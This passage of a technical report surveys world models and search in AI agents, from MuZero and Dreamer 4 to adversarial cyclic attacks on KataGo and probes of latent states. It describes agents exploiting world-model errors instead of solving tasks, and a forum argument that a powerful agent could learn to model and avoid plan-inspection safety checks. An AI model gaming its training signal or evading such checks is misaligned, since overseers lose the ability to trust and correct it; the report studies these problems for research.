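| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did much better on most tasks that involved an object, but we can't attribute the difference to the search alone, because the two systems also had different networks and training data. A comparison of V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, used the same planning method for both. Cosmos took four minutes per action even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. It never picked up and placed the cup, which V-JEPA 2-AC did in 80% of the trials in the same lab.

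In the pick-and-place tasks, people did part of the planning by giving the robot images of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner moved on to the next image after a fixed number of steps. Without such help, a planner that looks one step ahead can't find a route that first leads away from the goal. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. In one reaching test, the distance was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one, although replanning after every step can make up for that.

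A learned critic could help with longer tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of earlier planners that minimise the distance to a goal "promising yet still limited". According to the summary in *VJEPA* (2026), its method shapes the latent states so that the distance between two states approximates a value function for getting from one to the other. An arm on the wrong side of a wall would then count as far from its goal, even if the images of its current state and its goal looked alike.

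Several 2026 systems keep the basic design. *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the distance to the goal at every predicted step, so a plan that gets close early scores better. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method with a fixed encoder and predictor for navigation, reaching, pushing and handling objects, with goals 25 steps away. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), the most direct successor, keeps the frozen V-JEPA encoder and the same kind of planner but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. According to the paper, this difference in data rules out a like-for-like comparison with V-JEPA 2-AC.

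### What search adds to a trained actor

An actor that has learned from millions of searches may not need to search again when it chooses an action. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by removing search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained actor gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

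| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing the actor's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, partly by providing better targets and partly by leading the agent to more useful experience. After training, the actor alone scored about 90% as high as the full agent. Search at that stage made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

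Extra search sometimes lowered scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator improved on the usual score by only about 2 points. Looking only two steps ahead during training produced a reasonably strong actor, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require less planning than people assume.

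*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, both with and without search. The results are Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Program | Actor alone | Critic alone | With 400 simulations |
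|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero with search was rated almost 700 Elo points higher than its actor alone, which gives it an expected score of about 98% against the actor. The critic also beat the actor in both programs. A program using a critic that scores only positions has to choose a move by comparing the positions after each legal move, which is already a one-step search.

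Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. A network with 270 million weights learned to predict these scores, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score. In this report's terms, the network is a critic that scores pairs of states and actions, with no separate actor.

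The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish occasional tactical errors more severely. In the tournament, the network was also rated 2299, clearly below AlphaZero with search.

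Even this program depends on search, which Stockfish carried out before training to compute the scores the network learned from. This would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. During play, the network sometimes failed to finish off a won game because several moves all had scores near 100%. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them.

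Later networks have improved on this, but they have not replaced search. Ruoss and colleagues report that Leela's newer chess transformers outperform theirs at a similar size and with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another network trained to play without search, again with Stockfish as its teacher. The top engines still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which are on a different scale from Lichess ratings.

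### Errors that search inherits

A search that picks the highest of many critic estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose five positions all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic outputs 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8. The search picks 0.8, which is 0.3 too high, even though the estimates average 0.54.

Silver and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why tree search suits neural networks. Traditional chess programs alternate between taking the highest and lowest score at successive moves, which can carry the largest error up to the root. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. They cancel only partly, because the search visits moves that look good more often.

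Hamrick and colleagues showed that MuZero's search depends heavily on the actor's prior. When they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the actor, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and picking the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than using the actor alone. The result was the same when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so the critic must have caused the problem. Its estimates were probably worst for actions the agent rarely took, as He and colleagues found for MuZero's world model.

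A larger search does not necessarily correct a bad estimate. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the fortress at +7, although +3 means a winning chance of over 99%. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game was drawn.

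### The attacks on KataGo

An opponent can look for such errors. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary also used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network instead of assuming an opponent like itself.

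The adversary found what is now called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo fails to recognise that the ring is in danger. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

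The attack could succeed even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Averaging the network's evaluations doesn't help if it makes the same mistake in every position that contains the ring. Perhaps the prior also leads the search away from the moves that would reveal the danger.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of the self-play games from positions that contain the trap. The resulting versions of KataGo defended well against the original adversary. For another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

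| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on trap positions | new cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on trap positions | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more trap positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
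| After nine rounds | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The defences made attacks harder, but the last adversary in the table still took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules.

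More search made the gift attack and the newly trained adversary in the last row less effective. But the larger ring still won more than half its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the superhuman threshold.

The remaining defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, and to test whether that design caused the blind spot, Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-strength Go program with a vision transformer instead. Cyclic attacks beat it too. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may never meet the situations that would expose its mistake.

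## How training ties the parts together

Parts with separate weights and losses can still depend on each other during training. An actor trained in imagination adapts to the world model's errors as well as its correct predictions. A world model trained for accuracy may be most accurate where this doesn't help the actor. If the parts share a network, the agent's goal can affect what the world model predicts.

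### The Doom experiment

The 2018 fireball experiment used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the score is the number of time steps the player survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the world model.

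In early attempts, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to states unlike the training data, where the world model is wrong. The controller also received the world model's internal memory as input, which they compare to letting a player see inside the game engine.

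They made the simulator harder to exploit by adding randomness. The world model gives probabilities for the next latent state, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw from them is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and averaged its real scores over 100 episodes:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
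| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

The world model represents the future as a mixture of distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing, and a low temperature makes the most likely outcome almost certain. Suppose firing has a probability of 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The formula AlphaZero uses for its visit counts would change that to about 0.23 at a temperature of 1.15 and about one in a million at 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber found that the monsters never fired at 0.1, whatever the controller did. The controller got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, which resulted more from a broken simulator than from a clever exploit. It then did slightly worse than random play in the real game.

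At higher temperatures, exploiting a particular error in the world model no longer works reliably, while dodging fireballs still helps. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated fireballs moved less predictably than those in the real game, so the simulation was harder. At 1.3, it was so hard that the controller learned less.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in this position as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". The simulated scores did not reveal the problem, since they were highest where the real scores were lowest, so Ha and Schmidhuber could only find the best temperature by testing in the real game.

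### Exploitation in a larger game

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found the same problem in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. The actor controlled one team and trained only in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Kieto then tested it in the real game against the software's built-in opponent.

Two training runs each reached about 30 wins in 60 real games as radiant, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and nothing measured in the simulator revealed it. Simulated rewards, simulated deaths and the other internal measures had correlations with real wins of at most 0.37 in absolute value. Real kills and real deaths had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins, because the actor was learning to stop fighting. Avoiding fights scored well in simulation because the simulator gave too many experience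 points for safe play and the reward function penalized dying.

Kieto removed the death penalty and added a penalty for differing from the actor that had done best in real games so far. The world model also kept training on the actor's newest games. The final actor won 70.2% of 600 real games as radiant. It won none as dire, but when the supplied opponent plays itself, radiant always wins. An untrained actor won no games on either side.

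Before it was retrained on the actor's games, the world model predicted the right number of falling towers on its original data, but 1.79 times the actual number on the final actor's games. Retraining brought its predictions to within 16% of the actual number, and Kieto estimates that the retrained model added 9.2 percentage points to the win rate, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 14.7.

The actor also seems to have inherited the world model's gaps. The model reproduced only 17% of the real stuns, and the actor stunned its victims before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied opponent. Kieto calls this link an inference, and the study covers only one game.

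Continuing to retrain the world model also helped in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026). On two puzzle games, the agent with a frozen world model did well at first but soon stopped improving, while the agent with a regularly updated model got better as it collected more experience. Retraining also ties the agent and the world model more closely together, because the model learns from the data the agent collects.

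### Why imperfect models mislead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under the real transition function T, and J_T′(π) its expected return in the world model T′. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

For example, suppose a world model of the five-cell corridor wrongly predicts that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 5, where the reward is. From cell 3, always going left scores 1 in the model and always going right scores 0.9. In the real corridor, always going left scores 0 and always going right still scores 0.9.

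The paper proves that for a large enough set of policies, such as all those that can change over time, a model that does not rank every policy in its true order reverses at least one pair. A model therefore cannot fail to distinguish some policies without also reversing a pair. The proof excludes cases in which every policy has the same value. If the agent chooses from a short list of policies, some models may avoid reversals, but the paper finds no general guarantee.

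The theorem doesn't give the size of the reversal or establish whether training would find it, so it doesn't show that imagination training must fail. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which a weaker form of exploitation can't occur. This supports the usual practice of keeping imagined sequences short, as DreamerV3 does with its 16 steps.

### Reward errors and dynamics errors

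An imagined return can be wrong because the reward predictor is wrong or because the world model predicts the wrong state. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put a separate limit on the effect of each. LeCun is one of the paper's authors. For an actor with a real return of J and an imagined return of Ĵ, they prove that

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

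Here ε_rew is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_dyn is the largest error in a predicted next state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the outputs of the dynamics, the reward function and the actor respond to a small change in their inputs. The formula applies only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1.

With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and both L_f and L_π at 0.5, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by about 42. Raising L_f to 0.7 leaves the reward multiplier at 10 but increases the dynamics multiplier to about 245, because each step passes more of the dynamics error on to the next. An actor that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a high L_π, which also increases the dynamics multiplier.

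Timor and colleagues tested the formula in 525 cases. It always held, but the typical limit was about 65 times the actual gap, so the formula is more useful for identifying what matters than for estimating the gap's size.

In a small artificial environment, they also measured how quickly the reward and dynamics errors shrink with more data. On their fitted curves, ten times as much data cuts the reward error by almost 90% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while the next state contains many. The exact figures depend on the networks and the environment.

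Random reward errors that average out to zero do limited harm, because training on more sequences reduces the noise they add. A systematic bias, however, remains no matter how many sequences the actor trains on. A trained reward predictor's errors are mostly systematic, because it makes the same mistake each time it receives the same latent state. The earlier corridor predictor, which gave 0.2 for entering cell 3, would have kept the agent going back and forth however long it trained in imagination.

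### Better predictions, worse control

A world model can also cause bad decisions when nothing exploits its errors. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plans with the cross-entropy method. Its world model is trained to predict the next state accurately, while its search looks for high rewards, a difference they call objective mismatch. Because the world model's loss doesn't include reward, an error that ruins a plan may increase the loss no more than an error that doesn't affect the plan.

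"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared 1,000 world models for Cart Pole and 2,400 for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to lead to higher reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole range of states.

They also used an evolution strategy to adjust the last layer of one Cart Pole model, about 1% of its weights, to lower the agent's reward without making predictions on held-out data less accurate. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy slightly improved. The planned actions barely changed except at one moment. This proves that a model can lead to lower reward without predicting less accurately, but not that normal training produces such models. The comparison of thousands of normally trained models is better evidence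 that mismatch arises in practice.

Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example less the farther it was from an expert's path. The agent then learned Cart Pole from less data, but the method requires knowing a good path in advance. Training only on states very close to the path made control worse, because the agent's slightly random planning took it into states the model hadn't learned.

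Researchers still study objective mismatch. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, states that a model's accuracy often has no correlation with the quality of the actions it leads to. *World-in-World* (2025) found that good-looking video predictions don't guarantee success at a task, and that responding correctly to actions matters more. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a model that predicted a robot's touch readings with a similarity score of 0.456 had a success rate of 0%, while a model that scored only 0.278 had a success rate of 70%. The paper suggests that success depends on details such as the timing of contact, which the similarity score largely misses.

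### How a goal gets into the world model

One remedy for objective mismatch is to train the world model to predict rewards and values, as MuZero does, but the goal then determines what the latent state contains. Reward gradients can also make a world model that predicts images depend partly on the goal, although blocking them reduced DreamerV2's performance only slightly.

A goal can also influence a world model's predictions through the model's inputs. Suppose the model receives the agent's current task and actions. In recordings where the task is to find diamonds, diamonds turn up more often than usual. The model might then predict a diamond because of the task, even if the agent's actions would never lead to one.

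The choice of training data can have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of randomly chosen digging scenes end with a diamond. If half the training data are random scenes and the other half are chosen because they end with a diamond, the model will learn to predict a diamond about 50% of the time. An actor trained on its predictions would dig in places where it has almost no chance of finding one.

### Dreamer 4: barriers inside one transformer

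Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, has barriers against all of these routes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to train it to collect diamonds in Minecraft, with no practice in the game itself. Its world model, actor, critic and reward predictor share one transformer, a network that processes vectors called tokens. Each token can take in information from other tokens unless engineers block the connection.

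Training has three stages:

1. A tokenizer with 400 million weights learns to compress video frames into tokens and rebuild the frames from them. The researchers then freeze it and train a transformer with 1.6 billion weights to predict the tokens of the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. They add task tokens, which tell the transformer what the agent should be doing, such as mining iron ore. Small output networks read these tokens and learn to predict the human player's actions and the rewards. This produces a cloned policy, an actor that imitates people.
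3. The agent practises in sequences that the transformer generates. Only the actor's output network and a new critic learn at this stage, while the transformer stays frozen.

The task tokens can read all the other tokens, but none of the others can read them, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the actions the actor chooses. Gradients can still flow from the task tokens back into the rest of the transformer. In the second stage, errors in the predicted actions and rewards therefore change the shared weights and can affect which features the transformer represents. The researchers continue to train the transformer on video prediction during this stage to preserve what it learned earlier.

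Different losses use different data to avoid "optimistic generations". Half the sequences are a uniform sample of the recordings, and the other half show a player completing one of 20 tasks. The world model's prediction loss applies only to the uniform half, while the actor learns to imitate people only from the half with completed tasks.

In the third stage, the actor's loss is

L = 0.5 × mean_{D⁻} ln π(a|s) − 0.5 × mean_{D⁺} ln π(a|s) + 0.3 × mean KL[π ‖ π_clone]

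D⁺ contains the imagined steps where the lambda-return was at least as high as the critic's estimate, and D⁻ contains the rest. Training makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely. The size of the difference between the return and the estimate doesn't matter, so a step with a greatly overestimated reward counts no more than one that is slightly better than expected.

The last term penalises the actor for departing from the cloned policy, and the penalty is greatest for actions that people almost never took. This should also limit model exploitation, because the world model has little data on those actions. Kieto's penalty is similar, but Kieto replaces the reference actor whenever a better one passes a test in the real game. Dreamer 4's reference never changes, because the agent can't train in the real game.

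The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. VPT is an earlier agent from OpenAI that learned to imitate players from 270,000 hours of web video. Gemma 3 is a vision-language model from Google, which the researchers fine-tuned on the Minecraft recordings. These are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
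|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before imagination training | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practice in the game, but it did so in only seven episodes (0.7%). Success rates for the iron pickaxe give a more reliable comparison. Imagination training raised that rate from 16.9% to 29% and made the agent faster.

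Building the actor on the world model had already raised the rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. The shared transformer helped, but part of that gain may come from more data, because the world model learned from all the recordings and the agent trained from scratch learned only from the relevant ones.

During the test, Dreamer 4 also followed a hand-written list of 25 steps, starting with mining logs and ending with mining diamonds. An otherwise similar imitation agent built on the world model, but without task inputs, made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. VPT had no such list, so it is fairer to compare Dreamer 4 with the agents that did.

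A person playing inside the world model also completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, the player could complete only 5. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that Dreamer 4's model is far from a full copy of the game. It can take in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

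### Do modules stay in their roles?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a part trained as a world model will remain only a world model. One reason it might not is that a network with limited capacity can save capacity by keeping only the distinctions that matter for the agent's goal, and its categories then contain information about the agent's preferences. Similarly, a planner that learns from the goal may pick up habits that serve it, and these could persist when the goal changes.

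*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a forum post, suggests that the world model or the configurator in LeCun's design could learn an implicit policy, especially if the whole system is trained end to end. The post's author later accepted that LeCun never says he would train it that way, but still expected the parts to adapt to each other, partly because the configurator has to learn to adjust all the others.

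Something like this may already happen in Oasis. After a person placed a few blocks inside it, large structures appeared that the person had not built. Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that Oasis had not learned the game's mechanics. Another possible explanation is that it had learned what players usually build next, and generated this as if it resulted from the player's actions.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed deliberately making the separation between the world model and the controller less strict. The world model would also predict the controller's actions, so it would learn to imitate skills such as walking. The small controller could then handle higher-level decisions.

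More worryingly, a module could itself become an optimiser that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. A commenter on the forum post thought training was less likely to produce such a module in LeCun's design, because the agent already has a search procedure and would gain less from another. Someone else replied that each module could do its job better by optimising something. Some networks have learned to plan without being given a search procedure, so this can't be ruled out.

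In a comment on the same post, Byrnes says he is "moderately optimistic" that a world model can remain only a world model and a critic only a critic. He argues that designers can tailor each part's algorithm and data structure narrowly to its task. For instance, a table that lists one value for each cell of the corridor cannot also store a hidden plan. The argument is weaker for a large transformer like Dreamer 4's, which can learn many kinds of computation.

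Byrnes's reply also answers the point about modules that pursue their own goals better than it answers the point about efficiency. MuZero's world model depends heavily on the agent's goal, but that doesn't make the model an optimiser.

Dreamer 4 offers some evidence on how much a barrier reduces efficiency. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer in the third stage, instead of freezing it, helps slightly but takes more computation and requires continued training on its earlier tasks to preserve those abilities. Freezing the world model therefore seems to do little harm, at least at that stage. But the transformer had already learned from actions and rewards in the second stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much a complete separation would reduce efficiency.

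## What can be read inside modular agents and single networks

An agent that searches records the outcomes it compares. When the agent in the five-cell corridor steps right from cell 3, its search tree contains the predicted move to cell 4, the reward in cell 5 and the lower score for going left. If cell 1 were dangerous, a program could read the tree before every move and block any plan that led there.

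### The case for inspecting plans

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that an agent with LeCun's design, which combines explicit search with a purely predictive world model, takes each action because it predicted that the action would lead to a particular low-cost state. If people can decode the world model's states, they can see that predicted outcome in advance and stop a catastrophic plan before it starts, without working out how the agent reasons. The post's author expects this to be much easier than inferring an agent's aims from an actor's activations, the numbers its network computes to produce an action.

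For this to work, an agent has to meet three requirements:

- People can decode its predicted states into something they understand.
- The plan they inspect is the one that determines the action.
- The predictions remain accurate outside the training data, because a dangerous plan may well be an unusual one.

Commenters mainly doubted the decoding. One objected that the agent would still be a "big old pile of vectors", and another thought interpretability looked extraordinarily hard in this design, though even harder in others. The post's author concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the safety checks and avoid them.

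The case applies only to agents that search when they choose an action. DreamerV3 doesn't, so it has no plan to inspect. Engineers could run the actor forward inside the world model to forecast the agent's behaviour, but the forecast would have no effect on which action the agent chooses.

### Pictures decoded from latent states

DreamerV3's image predictor can turn each latent state in an imagined sequence into a picture, so people can watch the sequence as a video. The actor receives the latent states rather than the video, so it can respond to information in them that the pictures don't show.

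An experiment with MuZero suggests that a decoded image can omit important information held in the latent state. MuZero normally has no image predictor, so Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder and trained versions on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. In Breakout, the agent averaged 359 points with the decoder and 383 without it. The decoder could not draw the ball, even when the latent state was computed directly from the real screen. The agent could hardly have scored that well without information about the ball, so the latent state probably contained it. As with DreamerV2 in Video Pinball, the ball is so small that omitting it adds little to the decoder's training error.

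A picture can also show things the actor ignores, like the flickering lamp in the corridor. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), whether a world model helps an agent act is a stronger test than whether its pictures look plausible. That is a sensible test of performance, but an agent can pass it without being readable.

### Reading states with probes

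A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as the ball's position, from a network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Researchers often score a probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models that had learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts image tokens, and DIAMOND generates each frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true positions from the games' own memory and trained linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. These are the best R² scores for Breakout:

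| What the probe predicts | From IRIS | From DIAMOND | From raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The paddle scores are weak evidence about the world models, since a probe can read the paddle almost perfectly from raw pixels. The ball scores are better evidence that the models extract useful information, but a plan check that relied on the ball's height would often be wrong. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes scored 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball's position.

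A linear probe can score low even when the activations contain the information. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, one scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while a small neural network scored 0.91 from the same activations. Researchers may also find information in a part of the agent that the actor doesn't use as input. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested several places in DreamerV3 and could reliably read the task's main quantity only from the encoder's probabilities for the code z. The the state that the actor uses consists of the drawn code and the memory, and neither passed the test.

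Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the direction each probe had found, to test whether the model uses the information the probes read. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But larger shifts in almost any direction might do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, so the experiment doesn't establish that the predicted ball moved the right way.

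### Decoding several steps ahead

The world model generates the states in a plan, and these are harder to decode than states encoded from real observations. Guei and colleagues ran recorded actions through MuZero's dynamics function and decoded the resulting states into images after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the images stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, errors accumulated faster, especially for small or moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The models had trained on five-step sequences, and in Atari only predictions of about that length stayed close to the real game.

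The researchers also decoded states from the beginning of training, which the finished agent would rarely visit. The pictures were worse in all five games. They showed stones on empty parts of the board and left out bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball. Similarly, MuZero's value predictions are least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

These versions of MuZero were probably easier to decode than the original. The decoder's loss also trained the latent states, and in the Atari games another loss pulled each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real screen.

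Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero plays well despite these errors because its search corrects for them, although very large searches lowered its performance. Tree search averages over many simulations, so it can choose a good move even if many individual predictions are wrong. This makes the plan harder to inspect, because a person who reads one branch of the tree may see an outcome that will never happen.

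### The predicted effects of actions

A world model can represent the present correctly and still be wrong about what an action will change. Vakalis tested these two abilities separately on simulated control tasks. For the running robot Cheetah, the test went as follows:

1. Train a probe to read the robot's speed from latent states of real observations.
2. From the same starting point, run slightly different actions for five steps in the simulator and in the world model.
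3. Check that the probe can detect the actions' effects in the real outcomes.
4. Use the same probe to compare the imagined effects with the real ones.

Vakalis tested several separately trained copies of two world models, LeWorldModel and PreJEPA. In the Finger Spin task, a simulated finger spins an object. An R² below 0 for an action's effects means that the predictions are worse than assuming the action changes nothing.

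| Task and world model | Present state | Real effects | Imagined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 copies) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 copies) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 copies) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, all three copies of LeWorldModel did much worse than predicting no effect. Their latent states as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part that determined speed changed in an almost unrelated direction and by 1.7 to 2.6 times too much. Comparing the whole predicted and real latent states would therefore have made the models seem more accurate than they were. They failed even in situations typical of an agent doing the task.

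The probe worked poorly on Cheetah, capturing only 13 to 20% of the variation even in the real effects. The results in the other two rows are also much less striking, and Vakalis does not claim that these errors made an agent fail. But every copy's imagined outcomes were less accurate than the real outcomes read with the same probe.

Accurate reward predictions don't rule out this kind of error. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah. Agents whose models were worse at predicting the robot's movement earned less reward, yet all five predicted rewards about equally well. The largest had nearly the best reward predictions, the worst movement predictions and a very low return. This is only a correlation across five related models on one task.

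Vakalis found that disagreement among several trained predictors was a useful guide to a prediction's error near the training data but was less useful further away, where engineers would most need it to detect unreliable plans.

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, argue that world models can control an agent well without capturing how its environment works, which limits what people can learn from them. Their model learns from observations and actions without rewards. They report that it reproduces the true system over long periods with at least ten times fewer weights than DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 or LeWorldModel. Much of the evidence comes from 71 attractors, mathematical systems that settle into characteristic patterns, so it is unclear how well the method handles environments with many interacting objects.

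### Human and new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's plans can be read without a decoder because its world model is the rules of the game. Every position in its search tree is an ordinary chess position, and the rules predict the result of a move exactly, however unusual the position. The search also determines the move. AlphaZero therefore comes closer than MuZero to meeting all three requirements, but a person who can read its plan may still not know why its network rates one position above another.

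*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in the network at different stages of training. By the end of training, the probes could accurately predict many of them, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its loss did not reward human-like play. Many concepts became readable at about the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A probe can show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

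*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions and searched for directions in its activations that might represent a concept. They kept a concept if they could teach it to another AI agent and if a mathematical comparison of human games with AlphaZero's suggested that it was new. They illustrated each concept with chess puzzles because there were no words for it.

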